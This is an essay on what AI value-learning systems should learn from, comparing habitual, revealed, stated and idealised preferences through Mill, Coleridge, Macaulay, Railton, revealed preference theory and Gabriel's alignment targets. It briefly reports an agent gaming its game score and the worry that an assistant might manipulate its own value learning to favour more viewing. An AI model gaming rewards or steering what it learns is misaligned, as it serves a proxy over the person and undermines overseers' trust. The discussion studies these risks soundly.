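# Habitual preferences and real interests: what should a system that learns human values learn from?

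## The question and its terms

In value learning, an AI system infers what people value from evidence, such as their choices and their answers to questions, instead of pursuing a goal that a programmer specified in advance. This evidence often conflicts. For example, a woman might open a video feed on most nights but say she would rather read. When she picks up her phone after dinner, an assistant that decides what to show her could go by what she does and start the feed, or go by what she says and open the novel she is halfway through. It could also try to work out what she would want if she knew more about how she feels after each kind of evening, and that could be either the feed or the novel.

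The English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861) that nobody can tell what is "practically a man's interest" without knowing his habits of feeling and thinking. On this view, the evenings a person spends on her feed are good evidence of what motivates her, though Mill also thought that habit could fix a person's attention on the lesser of two goods.

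### Interest and preference

The word "interest" has two senses in this discussion. In the usual philosophical sense, a person's interest is what is good for her, and whatever serves it raises her well-being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Well-Being* describes well-being as how well a person's life is going for that person, and distinguishes this from moral and aesthetic value. So the claim that reading is in the woman's interest is about how well her own life goes, not about whether novels are a worthier pastime than videos.

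Philosophers disagree about what well-being is, and the disagreement matters even when judging a single evening. A hedonist would compare how much pleasure, minus pain, the feed and the novel bring her, presumably over months as well as minutes. A desire theorist would ask which evening gives her more of what she wants, but what she wants is itself unclear. An objective-list theorist holds that some things benefit a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them, and might include understanding or friendship.

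Mill's phrase "practically a man's interest" refers to what moves a person to act, or her practical interest. After dinner, that interest may be entirely in the feed, even if an hour with the novel would do her more good.

Her nightly turn to the feed is a habitual preference, a standing tendency, formed by repetition, to want or choose one thing over another. An observer can see only her choices, not the tendency itself. Economists call the ranking they infer from choices a revealed preference. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) defines revealed preferences as the tastes that rationalise a person's observed actions, that is, make sense of them. Hers rank the feed above the novel on most nights. The paper contrasts revealed preferences with normative preferences, which represent the person's actual interests, and lists conditions under which the two are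 likely to differ, including passive choice. If the feed starts each new video by itself, she never actively chose a good share of what she watches, and a log of minutes watched will not separate that share from the rest.

A stated preference is the ranking a person gives when asked, in a survey, a rating or a comparison. The woman says she would rather read. But her stated preferences may also conflict. She might give a thumbs-up to a video that has just made her laugh, then tell a friend on Sunday morning that she wastes her evenings. A system that relied on her word would have to decide which of these to count, or how to weigh them.

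An idealised preference is what she would want under improved conditions, such as full information and clear reasoning. Suppose she knew how well she sleeps after each kind of evening, how many books she would finish in a year, and how much of the feed she remembers a week later. She might then want to read, as she says she does. Or she might realise that she says this because it sounds better, and that after a day at work the feed gives her a rest that a novel would not. Her idealised preference can therefore differ from what she would choose if she simply had the willpower to act on her stated one.

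All of these agree on many matters. If a man picks tea over coffee, says he likes tea better, and would still like it better however much he learned, he poses no problem for a system that brings him drinks. The woman's case is hard because the same record of evenings fits several accounts of her. She may want to read and keep failing to. She may want the feed and be a little embarrassed by it. Or she may want the novel in the morning and the feed at night, with neither want more truly hers. Watching her for another month would not by itself show which account is right.

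### Why designers have systems learn the goal

Given this trouble, a designer might prefer to skip the inference and write the goal down. The assistant could be told to maximise the minutes she spends with it, which is easy to measure but would favour the feed every night, regardless of the effect on her sleep. Or it could be told to get her through thirty pages an evening, which would lead it to press her to read even when she has the flu. Each goal is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the designer cares about, and a system that optimises hard for a proxy will find ways to increase it that don't serve what the designer cares about. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, recounts the case of CoastRunners, a computer game in which an artificial agent trained to maximise its score went in circles, scoring highly without ever finishing the race.

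In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares describes the general worry using a superintelligent machine, one far more capable than any human. The machine would do what its programmers programmed it to do, which might differ from what they intended, because a formal specification could match their intentions poorly. This worry motivates the proposal to have the system learn what to value. *Superintelligence 21*, a set of discussion notes on the subject, compares the system to someone who wants to help a friend but does not know what she needs. He acts on his best guess while continuing to learn about her situation.

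In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed that a version of this works for a small task. They trained a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is easy to recognise but hard to describe in a formula. A person picked the better of two proposed behaviours, and the algorithm used these judgements to infer what the person wanted (OpenAI, *Learning from human preferences*). The backflip took about 900 judgements. DeepMind (2017) reported that in some cases half an hour of feedback from a non-expert was enough. The same idea underlies reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce the outputs that people's ratings or comparisons favour.

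A backflip is an easy case, though, because the evaluator can see whether the robot has done one, and nobody has a nightly habit that contradicts that judgment. Armstrong (2015) points out in *Motivated Value Selection* that learning values also differs from learning facts because the agent already has values while it is learning new ones, and these can affect how willing it is to learn and how likely it is to manipulate the process. For example, an assistant that already scores well when she watches more would gain from evidence that she likes watching.

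Even when a system learns its goal, the designer still has to decide what that goal is, because someone must choose the training data and say what they are evidence of. Gabriel bases this on the distinction between facts and values. What people do, and even what they already believe, does not settle what anyone ought to do, because people can be mistaken. A designer who trains the assistant on the woman's viewing history has made this decision for her, perhaps without noticing.

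### Six things a system could aim at

Gabriel distinguishes six possible targets for alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want them to or as they should. He mainly considers the case of one person and one agent, so the list applies fairly easily to the woman and her phone.

| Target | The agent does… | On the woman's phone |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | what the person tells it to do | She taps the feed's icon and the feed opens |
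| Expressed intentions | what the person means it to do | She asks for something short before bed, and it stops after one video |
| Revealed preferences | what the person's behaviour shows she prefers | It starts the feed at the usual hour |
| Informed preferences | what she would want it to do if she were rational and informed | It offers what she would pick if she knew how each kind of evening turns out |
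| Interest or well-being | what is objectively best for her | It favours the evening that does her most good, sleep included |
| Values | what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines this | It also counts other people, such as a partner whom the noise keeps awake |

Gabriel goes down the list and finds a problem with each option. An agent that follows instructions may take them too literally, as when King Midas asked that everything he touched should turn to gold and got his wish. An agent that understands intentions avoids this, but people's intentions can be misinformed or harmful, and a fast-moving system cannot always wait for someone to form one. An agent can learn from behaviour without anyone having to tell it what they want, yet people often choose what harms them. The preferences people would have if they were informed and reasoned well avoid many of those errors,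 but such a person could still want almost anything, including her own ruin. An objective standard of interest addresses that problem but does not settle how to weigh one person's interest against another's. Gabriel favours values, arguing that moral principles can combine respect for a person's directions with limits on what the agent may do.

Stated preference has no row of its own. The woman's remark that she would rather read is an opinion about her evenings. It is not an instruction, since she has not asked the phone to do anything, and it may not be an intention for tonight. A system could treat the remark as evidence about several of the targets, most obviously her informed preferences, but how good that evidence is remains open.

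### What alignment papers have aimed at

Published work seldom makes this choice explicitly. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and scored them on questions such as whether the paper defines values, whether it treats them as preferences or as principles, and whose values it means. They found that 79% of the papers neither defined nor described values. Preferences stood in for values in 82% of the papers, while 9% worked from principles. No particular group of people whose values the system should follow was named in 91%.

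The preference is typically a comparison in which a human rater or another model picks the better of two responses a language model has produced to a prompt. Smart and colleagues trace the practice to revealed preference theory and score it all under one heading, which is too broad for the woman's case. A rater who compares two responses is answering a question, so the verdict is closer to a stated preference than to a record of how anyone lives. The 82% therefore includes both papers that would treat her evenings as evidence of what she values and papers that would rely on her remark instead. The scoring had no separate category for what she would want if better informed, or for what would be good for her.

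Ouyang and colleagues, in a 2022 paper on training language models with human feedback, acknowledged that their procedure aligned the model with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their own labellers and researchers, and not with human values in any broader sense. Burns and colleagues, writing in 2023 about supervising models more capable than their supervisors, assumed that nobody needs to settle the philosophy of human values before making a superhuman research system safe enough to avoid catastrophe. That seems reasonable, since almost any account of human values rules out catastrophe. The assumption is less helpful for a product that has to recommend either a video or a novel, because the accounts disagree about which to choose.

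The percentages come from papers from 2016 to 2024, so they don't cover the last two years of work. For their survey, Smart and colleagues started from four highly cited seed papers, collected 576 papers that cite them, ranked these by citations and kept the 94 that treated values as a central concern. Three of the four seeds have "human preferences" or "human feedback" in their titles. Papers that cite them are among the most likely in the field to work with preferences, so the 82% probably describes that line of research better than it describes alignment research as a whole.

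The annotators' agreement also varied by question. The paper reports overall agreement of around 85%, but the average across the fifteen questions in its table is closer to 70%. Pairs of annotators agreed 85.5% of the time on whether a paper treats values as preferences or principles, and 75.1% of the time on whether it defines value. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for agreement expected by chance (0 is chance level, 1 is perfect), is 0.47 for the preference question and 0.22 for the definition question. Kappa tends to be low when most answers are the same, as they are here, so these figures probably understate the agreement. Even so, the finding about preferences is more reliable than the finding about definitions. The survey also reports that 53% of the papers treat values as static, but annotators agreed on that question only 51% of the time, which is too low to rely on the finding.

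## Mill's claim that a person's interest depends on character

Researchers who use preferences as a proxy for values need some reason to think that what a person prefers is connected with what is good for her. Mill tied a man's practical interest to his habitual feelings and thoughts, but he did so while explaining how governments go wrong, and that purpose limits what his claim can mean. Read without that context, the claim can seem to give researchers the reason they need, because if knowing a man's interest means knowing his habits, a system that has learned the habits would seem to have learned the interest.

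### Why a majority might misrule

The sentence comes from the sixth chapter of *Considerations on Representative Government*, which deals with the dangers of that form of government. One is what Mill calls "sinister interests", the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's phrase for interests that conflict with the general good. A king, for example, has an interest in heavy taxes and in silencing his critics. Mill thought that everyone admitted kings and aristocracies had such interests, but that some people assumed too easily that democracies did not. Where manual labourers formed the majority, he feared they might push an unfair share of taxation onto the rich, obstruct new machinery, or end piecework so that quick workers earned no more than slow ones.

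An opponent could say that none of this is in the labourers' real interest, since it would discourage work and saving and leave them worse off in the end. Mill replied that there are also strong arguments that a king is best off ruling justly over a prosperous and educated people, yet kings had only occasionally seen it that way, and he knew of no oligarchy that had. He saw no reason to expect more of labourers. People's conduct depends on what they suppose their interest to be, and when they are thinking only of themselves, they mostly go by what is near and obvious.

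Mill also grants that the measures might benefit every unskilled labourer then alive, because the harm from reduced saving could take more than a lifetime to arrive. His example is the despotism of the Caesars, which he says greatly benefited the generation that saw it begin. It ended the civil wars and curbed corrupt officials, and the decay that followed was gradual. The concession strengthens his case, because it means a majority could misrule without being wrong about its own selfish interest, and the harm would fall on its descendants.

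### From the observer's view to the man's habits

Mill then turns from classes to a single man. He says we learn very little about what determines the man's actions by asking what an unprejudiced observer would consider his interest. He supports this with a maxim he credits to the poet and philosopher Samuel Taylor Coleridge: "the man makes the motive, not the motive the man". Mill doesn't say where Coleridge wrote it.

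Coleridge made much the same point in "Motives and Impulses", a short entry in *Omniana*, a collection Robert Southey published in 1812. Shakespeare Navigators' *A Note on "The Motive-Hunting of Motiveless Malignity"* reprints the entry. Coleridge says that a man's motive for a particular action is extremely hard to determine, but that fortunately it matters little. He thinks it better to ask what the man habitually wishes for and pursues, and to infer from that the impulses that usually cause his conduct. By "motive" Coleridge means the thing that attracts, and by "impulse" the appetite that makes it attractive. A haunch of venison is a motive for a healthy man who has been exercising outdoors, but not for the same man when he is ill.

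Coleridge applies this to Iago, the villain of *Othello*, who gives three different reasons for his conduct in turn. Coleridge thinks Iago made them all up and is driven by a restless nature, pride in his intellect and a love of exerting power, especially over people who are better than he is. Someone trying to learn what Iago wants would therefore do much better to watch what he keeps doing than to ask him. The entry does not contain the maxim itself, so it is good evidence that Coleridge held the view but weaker evidence about where Mill found the wording.

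Mill next divides everybody's interests into those they care for and those they do not. A selfish man has "cultivated the habit" of caring for his selfish interests and not for the ones he shares with other people. An improvident man cares for his present interests and not for his distant ones. The distant ones may be much larger on any correct calculation, but that makes little difference if the habits of his mind keep his thoughts and wishes on the present.

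An improvident man might only need someone to show him the calculation, but Mill's main example rules out that remedy. He imagines a man who beats his wife and mistreats his children, and says it would be pointless to try to persuade him that he would be happier living with them in love and kindness. He would be happier if he were the kind of person who could live like that, but he isn't, and it is probably too late for him to become one. He takes no pleasure in his family's pleasure and does not care for their affection, so domineering seems to him a greater good than anything he could get from being loved. If someone did convince him that his kinder neighbour was happier, Mill expects that this would only make him angrier.

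The tyrant's problem is therefore more than a false belief. Up to this point Mill has written mostly about what people suppose their interest to be, which suggests an error that information could correct. A good historian might persuade a king who wrongly thinks that plunder will make him secure. The tyrant's case concerns what a man is able to care about, and there Mill expects information to do nothing, or to do harm. The chapter contains both kinds of case without separating them, though they call for different treatment.

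Mill ends the passage by likening two things: telling a man who cares only for his own ease that public-spirited people are happier, and telling a worm how much better off it would be as an eagle. This overstates his case, because a worm cannot become an eagle, whereas the selfish man became selfish by cultivating a habit, which suggests that he could once have cultivated a different one. Mill is more careful when he writes "probably too late" about the tyrant. He is more hopeful still, at least about whole peoples, in the first chapter of *Considerations on Representative Government*, where he says that they do most easily what they are used to, but that they also learn to do new things, and that dwelling on a strange idea can make it familiar.

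### Predicting a man and knowing what is good for him

The claim that a man's practical interest depends on his habits can be read in two ways. On the predictive reading, habits show what will move him. On the welfare reading, they determine what benefits him, so something he has no habit of caring about cannot be good for him. A system built on the predictive reading could forecast what the woman with the video feed will do after dinner. If the welfare reading were right, the same system could also determine how she ought to spend her evening.

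Most of what Mill wrote supports the predictive reading. He introduces the passage as about interest "as a principle determining their actions", and the word "practically" fits that subject. He says that people all have interests they do not care for, which would be a contradiction if caring made something an interest. He thinks the tyrant's neighbour is probably the happier man, and that people who care for others are on average happier than those who do not. He allows that there is a correct calculation of present and distant interests, and that the improvident man acts against it. His test of competent judges, which ranks pleasures by the preferences of people who know both, would also make little sense if each person's habits determined his interests.

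The welfare reading does have one phrase in its favour. Mill says the tyrant finds a greater good in domineering than he "would be capable of deriving" from his family's affection. "Capable" suggests a fact about the man and not just an opinion of his, though Mill qualifies it by saying that this is how things stand "to his perceptions". A little notation shows how much the phrase could support. Let W(c, a) be how well a man's life goes when he has character c and acts in way a, and take happiness as the measure, as Mill does here. Mill is committed to

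W(caring, kind) > W(tyrannical, domineering),

since he says the man would be happier if he were the kind of person who could live lovingly. If "capable" describes a fact, he also holds that

W(tyrannical, domineering) > W(tyrannical, kind),

because a man who went through the motions of kindness while taking no pleasure in it would lose his one satisfaction and gain little in return. The two statements are consistent. The second compares what the man could do while he stays as he is, and it makes his best conduct depend on his habits. The first compares whole lives, and there his habits are what is wrong with his life. So the most that Mill's words support is a conditional version of the welfare reading: given that a person's character will not change, what serves him best depends partly on what he is able to enjoy.

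Even the conditional version leaves out the wife and children. Mill is asking what the man's interest is, and the answer gives nobody a reason to help him pursue it. Mill uses his knowledge of people's habits to obstruct them. Since he expects labourers and employers each to follow their class interest, he wants a Parliament in which each side influences about the same number of votes. Neither side can then pass an unjust measure alone, and the minority on each side who care about justice can decide the outcome. He says that governments "must be made for human beings as they are", or as they could soon become, and he designs checks on them. A designer who quoted the sentence about habit to justify giving people more of whatever they usually choose would be using Mill's prediction for nearly the opposite purpose.

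### Macaulay's objection and whether habits answer it

In his essay "Government", Mill's father, the philosopher James Mill, had relied on the idea that people follow their interest. He argued that any man who can take what he desires from others will do so, and that kings and aristocracies must therefore plunder without limit. In his view, only the community as a whole could have no sinister interest. The historian Thomas Babington Macaulay attacked the essay in "Mill on Government", published in the *Edinburgh Review* in March 1829 and reprinted in *The Miscellaneous Writings and Speeches*.

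Macaulay objected partly that the theory does not fit the facts. Hundreds of absolute princes had reigned in Europe over the previous two centuries, and he doubted that any of them had left his subjects with bare subsistence and constant terror, as James Mill's reasoning required. He thought James Mill had looked at only half of human nature. People want wealth and power, but they also want to be well thought of, and James Mill himself had written elsewhere that hardly any pain compares with the pain of other people's disapproval. Macaulay turned this into a mock theorem that no ruler will ever do anything that hurts the people, because hurting them always earns their disapproval, their disapproval causes him pain, and no ruler will do what causes himself pain.

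Macaulay pressed the point hardest on marriage. James Mill had said that women could do without the vote because almost all of them had interests that were included in those of their fathers or husbands. Macaulay answered that one might as well say a king's interest is included in that of his people. An English husband could legally keep his wife on the bare minimum and spend the rest on himself. A husband who loves his wife spends more on her because he enjoys seeing her pleased, and one who dislikes her may still do so for fear of what the neighbours would say.

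A defender of James Mill could reply that the generous husband is following his interest too, since he enjoys his wife's pleasure or wants the neighbours' respect. Macaulay's charge of emptiness applies to this reply. If a man's interest is whatever he chooses, then "men follow their interest" means only that men do what they choose, and no conduct could count against it. The claim would fit a miser and a saint equally well, so nobody could use it to work out how a king will behave. If "interest" instead means something definite, such as wealth and power, the generous husband shows that the claim is false.

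The younger Mill took this criticism seriously. He says in his *Autobiography*, in a passage quoted in Liberty Matters' *Two James Mill Myths, Part II* (2014), that he was "not at all satisfied" with his father's reply. James Mill treated the criticism as an attack on reason itself. His son thought James should have replied that he was arguing for parliamentary reform, not writing a scientific treatise on politics.

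Parts of Mill's 1861 chapter read like a better answer to Macaulay. Macaulay had argued that a poor majority would plunder the rich even if it lost by this in the long run, because the gain was immediate and each man could hope to escape the consequences. He also argued that a whole generation might enrich itself at the expense of the next. Mill makes both points himself. His tyrant, who has "no pleasure in their pleasure", is also nearly the opposite of Macaulay's husband, who enjoys seeing his wife pleased. Mill does not mention Macaulay in the passage, so the resemblance may be coincidence, but he had certainly thought about the dispute.

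Whether Mill's claim is empty, as Macaulay objects, depends on how we learn about a person's habits. Suppose a neighbour has watched the tyrant for ten years. She has seen him overrule his wife on matters that made no difference to him and pick quarrels with tradesmen he could have ignored. She concludes that he loves to domineer, and predicts that if he is offered two jobs at the same pay, he will take the one with people under him. She would be wrong if he took the other. Her claim about his interest rests on evidence she had before the choice, so it does not just restate the choice, and Macaulay's objection does not apply to it.

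The answer works less well as the evidence gets closer to the act. If all she knows is that he has shouted at dinner every night, she can predict that he will shout tonight. That prediction could also fail, so it isn't empty, but the word "interest" adds nothing to it because she is only extending a run of observations. Similarly, a log of the woman's evenings supports a confident prediction that she will open the feed tomorrow, but not of what she would do if the app disappeared. She might go to bed early if she uses the feed for rest, or ring a friend if she uses it for company.

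Mill's claim becomes circular again if the neighbour redescribes the tyrant's habits after every surprise. If he takes the job with no subordinates, for example, she can say that he must have loved quiet more than power all along, and the theory then fits any choice he makes. To keep the claim testable, she has to say what his habits are before he chooses and count the predictions that fail. Coleridge's advice to ask what a man habitually pursues has the same weakness if one can redescribe the pursuit afterwards.

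### Whether something can benefit a person it leaves cold

The welfare reading could still be true even if Mill did not hold it. The philosopher Peter Railton gives a serious argument for something like it in *Facts and values*, a 1986 essay reprinted in his *Facts, Values, and Norms* (2003). He says that what is intrinsically valuable for a person must be connected with what that person would find at least somewhat compelling or attractive if rational and aware. A theory that dropped this requirement would give us "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good".

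Suppose someone tells a man that his inherited collection of antique clocks is the best thing in his life. He has learned all about the clocks and lived with them for years, but he feels nothing for them. It is hard to see what could make them good for him, as opposed to valuable or beautiful. Fanciullo notes in *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare* that many philosophers think Railton's claim expresses something true, though they disagree about exactly how to understand it.

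Railton's condition is too weak to support the welfare reading. It is a necessary condition, so a good must be able to attract the person, but it does not follow that whatever attracts him is good for him. The tyrant loves domineering, so domineering meets the condition, but this does not show that it is good for him. The condition also concerns what a person could come to find attractive, which covers far more than what he habitually wants. A woman who has never heard a string quartet has no habit of wanting to hear one, but the condition allows it to be good for her if she would love it on hearing it. What a person could come to want is nearly the same as what he habitually wants only if he is like the tyrant, whose habits have apparently destroyed his capacity to find other things attractive.

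Whether affection would be good for the tyrant also depends on what "rational and aware" means. If awareness means knowing that his neighbour is happier, then, as Mill has already told us, that happiness would not attract him, and by Railton's condition his family's affection would not be good for him. If it means knowing what it is like to enjoy being loved, he might be attracted, but by then he would have acquired much of his neighbour's character. Loeb (1995) makes the general objection that the idealisation in Railton's account undermines its internalism, the requirement that a person's good be linked to his own motivation. The tyrant shows how that might happen, because the more one changes him to make him respond to affection, the less one can learn from his response about the man he actually is.

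Health is the usual example against tying a person's good to what he cares about, since treating a man's high blood pressure seems to benefit him even if he is indifferent to it. Taken alone, the example is weaker than it looks, because Railton is concerned with what is intrinsically valuable, or good as an end in itself. A defender can say that lower blood pressure is good for the man, even if he has no habit of caring about it, because it prevents a stroke, which would stop him doing things he does care about.

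Severe depression is a harder case for defenders of the habit view. Someone who is badly depressed may find nothing attractive, including recovery, and may have been that way for so long that indifference is her habit. Recovery would plainly benefit her, but it could not if habits determined what is good for a person. Railton's condition allows recovery to be good for her if she would be drawn to it in a clearer state of mind, but then its being good for her depends on that state of mind and not on her actual habits. A newborn baby is also a problem for the habit view, because warmth is good for it from the first hour, when it has hardly any habits.

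I think these examples refute the view that a person's habits completely determine what is good for him, but not the conditional version of that view. A man who cannot enjoy music gets little from a concert ticket, and anyone choosing a present for him should know that. But someone who cared about him might also want to know how he came to have his habits, including whether he had ever been taught to listen to music.

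### How much depends on circumstances

Mill claims that what it is in a man's interest to do depends "less on any outward circumstances" than on what sort of man he is, so circumstances still play some part. In the next paragraph of the chapter, he gives them a large part. When men gain power, he says, their own interests take on an entirely new importance in their eyes. Other people worship them and they begin to worship themselves, and since they can now do as they like, they gradually lose the habit of looking ahead, even to consequences that will fall on them. Mill calls it absurd to infer from a man's conduct in private life that he would behave the same way if he were a despot on a throne.

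This limits the predictive reading, though the sentence about habit does not suggest it. Habits are a good guide to what a person will do in the circumstances where he formed them or where someone has observed them. After a large change they may mislead, first because he faces options he never had before, and later because the new situation has given him new habits. Mill concluded that we should not expect a class that seems modest and reasonable while others hold power over it to stay so once it rules. Similarly, how a woman spends her evenings during a year in a demanding job may be a poor guide to how she will spend them when the job ends.

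How far character outweighs circumstances is partly an empirical question. The obvious people to study are those whose circumstances have changed sharply, such as people who have won a lottery, lost a job or lost the use of their legs. If their happiness moves back towards its earlier level, which psychologists call adaptation, that suggests temperament matters a great deal to happiness. If it stays changed for years, circumstances matter more than someone who puts happiness down mostly to temperament would expect.

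Such evidence is easy to misread. It is better to compare lottery winners with players who bought as many tickets and lost than with their neighbours. Only chance separates winners from those players, whereas people who buy tickets may differ from people who don't. Disability and unemployment aren't assigned by lottery, so a researcher needs to have measured the same people before the event. Otherwise, losing his job will seem to have caused a man's unhappiness even if he had been unhappy for years. People can also change what they mean by their answers. Someone who rates his life at seven out of ten after an accident may be as happy as he was before, or he may have lowered his idea of what a ten would be.

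A researcher can calculate how much of the variation in happiness within a group goes with temperament and how much with circumstances, but the answer depends on the group. Among people with similar incomes, health and homes, circumstances will account for little of the variation because they hardly differ. If the sample also includes prisoners and refugees, that share will rise, though human nature hasn't changed. No single figure could therefore confirm or refute Mill's comparison for all times and places.

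Happiness ratings also wouldn't settle what moves people, which was Mill's subject. A man who has adapted to a wheelchair and rates his life as highly as before might still give most of what he owns to walk again. His rating would suggest that the loss had barely reduced his happiness, but his willingness to give up so much would show a practical interest as strong as any he had. Someone who knew only how he rated his life, or only what he would give to walk again, could easily be wrong about the other.

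## How economists read preferences from choices

Economists have traditionally placed the most trust in evidence of what a person will give up to get something. They had long explained purchases by assuming that buyers maximise utility, a number representing how highly a buyer ranks each bundle of goods, but nobody could measure utility directly. In 1938 the American economist Paul Samuelson proposed starting from the purchases instead. If a buyer takes bundle A when she could have afforded bundle B, she reveals a preference for A over B. With enough such comparisons, an economist can begin to work out her ranking without asking her about it.

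### When purchases fit a single ranking

The comparisons yield a ranking only if they don't contradict each other. The weak axiom of revealed preference is the requirement that a buyer who takes A when she could afford B never takes B when she could afford A. Write p·x for the cost of bundle x at prices p. If she buys x₁ at prices p₁ and a different bundle x₂ at prices p₂, the axiom requires that

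if p₁·x₂ ≤ p₁·x₁, then p₂·x₁ > p₂·x₂.

Suppose a shopper buys only peaches and plums. On Monday a peach costs 2 and a plum costs 1, and on Friday the prices are reversed.

| Day | Cost of 4 peaches and 2 plums | Cost of 2 peaches and 5 plums | What she buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 10 | 9 | 4 peaches and 2 plums |
| Friday | 8 | 12 | 2 peaches and 5 plums |

On Monday she could have bought the plum-heavy basket for 1 less, so her choice reveals a preference for the other one. On Friday she pays 12 for the plum-heavy basket when Monday's would have cost 8. If she always prefers more fruit to less, no fixed ranking explains both purchases. Without that condition, she could be indifferent between all baskets, and any purchases would be consistent. The axiom also assumes that her ranking stays the same from one purchase to the next, but it may have changed because, for example, a friend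 who loves plums might be coming to dinner on Friday.

The weak axiom compares purchases two at a time. With three or more goods, a buyer can pass every such comparison and still go round in a circle, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The generalised axiom rules out these circles: if a chain of revealed preferences leads from x to y, she must never buy y when x costs strictly less. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that nothing further is needed. Some continuous, increasing and concave utility function explains a finite set of purchases if, and only if, the set satisfies the generalised axiom. (Concave means, roughly, that extra units add less and less.)

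Afriat's theorem also provides a test that one can run on the data. For each purchase i, look for a utility number uᵢ and a positive weight λᵢ such that, for every pair of purchases,

uᵢ − uⱼ ≤ λⱼ pⱼ·(xᵢ − xⱼ).

The last part, pⱼ·(xᵢ − xⱼ), is how much more basket i would have cost than basket j on the day she bought j. On Monday, Friday's basket would have cost 1 less than Monday's, so u(Fri) − u(Mon) ≤ −λ(Mon), and Friday's basket must have the lower number. On Friday, Monday's basket would have cost 4 less than Friday's, so u(Mon) − u(Fri) ≤ −4λ(Fri), and Monday's basket must have the lower number. No numbers can satisfy both conditions.

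If Friday's prices were instead 3 for a peach and 1 for a plum, the basket she buys on Friday would cost 11 and Monday's would cost 14, which may be more than she had. The second condition would become u(Mon) − u(Fri) ≤ 3λ(Fri). Utilities of 2 for Monday and 1 for Friday, with both weights set to 1, would then satisfy all the conditions, but so would utilities of 200 and 1 with a large enough weight for Friday. The utilities therefore rank the baskets but don't measure how much she prefers one to the other.

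Passing the test may not mean much. If prices never change and the shopper spends more each week, she cannot fail it, because each new basket costs more than she spent in any earlier week. The test is demanding only when she has repeatedly turned down things she could afford.

### Describing choices and measuring welfare

A utility function fitted in this way can summarise what someone has bought and help predict what they will buy next. A grocer who wants to know what will happen if plums get more expensive doesn't need to know whether plums are good for his customers.

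Economists also use such functions to measure welfare. According to Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, economists usually judge whether people are better off mainly by how well their preferences are satisfied. This assumes that whatever ranks higher in a person's choices is better for her, which Afriat's theorem does not establish. For example, a smoker who buys cigarettes every week, and cuts back a little whenever the price rises, may pass the consistency test perfectly.

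One problem with the premise is that choices depend on beliefs. Suppose the woman with the video feed thinks she left her novel at her sister's, when it is in her bag. She opens the feed, and an observer who knows she has the novel with her concludes that she prefers the feed. The philosopher Daniel Hausman objects to revealed preference theory on these grounds. He defines a preference as a ranking of options that reflects everything a person considers relevant to their value. Preferences in this sense lead to choices only in combination with beliefs, so an observer can't infer a person's preferences from her choices without knowing what she believes. Hausman also points out that people have preferences about things they never get to choose. A chess player can't choose her opponent's moves, but she would rather her opponent blundered, and game theory could not describe the match without that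 preference.

Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, replies that the argument from beliefs shows only that an economist must mention beliefs when describing the options. The woman had a novel in her bag, but she chose between the feed and going without it on an evening when she believed she had no novel. If the economist describes the options as she saw them, a preference can still be just a pattern in her choices. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, argue instead that preferences are real mental states, which social scientists infer from behaviour much as physicists infer electrons.

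Thoma's reply seems sufficient for prediction, since the grocer can allow for what his customers believe about his plums without a theory of their minds. It is less helpful to someone who has only a record of behaviour. The record shows that the woman opened the feed but not where she thought her book was, so the correct description of her options has to come from another source.

The economist Amartya Sen raised a different problem in "Behaviour and the Concept of Preference" (1973) and "Rational Fools" (1977). People sometimes act from commitment, doing what they think is right even though they expect to be worse off for it. For example, a man might spend his only free Saturday giving evidence for a colleague he dislikes. If an economist records that he prefers the hearing to a day's fishing, the record predicts his conduct well, but it would be odd to conclude that the hearing did him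 more good. Sen distinguishes commitment from sympathy, in which other people's suffering makes a person feel worse. A man who helps a friend out of sympathy may well be better off for it.

Choices also depend on which options are on offer. In one of Sen's examples, a polite guest leaves the last apple in the bowl but would have taken it if there had been another. Adding a second apple changes her choice between the first apple and nothing, so her behaviour looks inconsistent. An economist can remove the inconsistency by treating "the last apple" and "one of two apples" as different options. Similarly, if the woman opens the feed on Monday and the novel on Tuesday, the economist can treat a novel after a hard day and a novel after an easy one as different options. But every evening differs from every other. If each difference creates a new option, no two choices can conflict, and the claim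 that she follows her preferences becomes as empty as the one Macaulay attacked. Somebody has to decide which differences matter to her, and cannot do so from her choices alone.

### Gabriel's objections to revealed preference as a target

Gabriel gives three reasons against having an AI system simply aim at the preferences that people's behaviour reveals.

People want things that harm them. They may not know about the harm, they may be addicted, or they may discount the future so steeply that a small pleasure now outweighs a large harm next year. Some want to hurt themselves. A plan can be consistent and forward-looking and still be bad for the person who follows it. This applies even to addiction, which an economist might describe as such a plan, following theories of rational addiction.

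People also have preferences about how others behave. A man may want his neighbours to stop seeing partners of their own sex, or want a rival to fail painfully. A system that counted these wants automatically would restrict other people's freedom or happiness to satisfy him. The objection to this concerns what he is entitled to have the system do, so it would stand even if the system had read his preferences perfectly and satisfying them made him happier.

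Gabriel's remaining objection concerns adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting their wants to limited options. He quotes Sen's observation that people with little opportunity and little hope may come to accept deprivations that more fortunate people would not. Suppose a firm has never promoted a woman, and a woman who works there as a clerk has stopped reading the notices for senior posts. A system that learned from her behaviour would stop showing them to her, so the firm's past discrimination would limit which jobs she hears about. Asking her might not help, since she may sincerely say that she isn't interested.

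This objection is hard to apply, because adjusting to one's limits is often sensible. A man of forty who gives up hope of becoming a concert pianist, and comes to enjoy playing for friends, has also adapted his wants to his options. Few people would want an adviser to ignore his enjoyment. The clerk's case seems different because her options were unjustly narrow, and perhaps because she would apply if the firm changed, but a record of what she reads shows neither fact.

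### Setting mistaken choices aside

Economists who study real behaviour have tried to use choices as evidence of welfare while removing the mistakes. They have many anomalies to explain. Infante and colleagues describe an experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990) in which some students received a coffee mug and named a price to sell it back, while others chose between a mug and various sums of money. Both groups would leave with either a mug or cash, but the median valuation was $7.12 among the sellers and $3.12 among the choosers. In a study by Read and van Leeuwen (1998), workers picked a snack to be delivered a week later. They were more likely to pick something unhealthy if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were hungrier, whatever time of day the snack would arrive.

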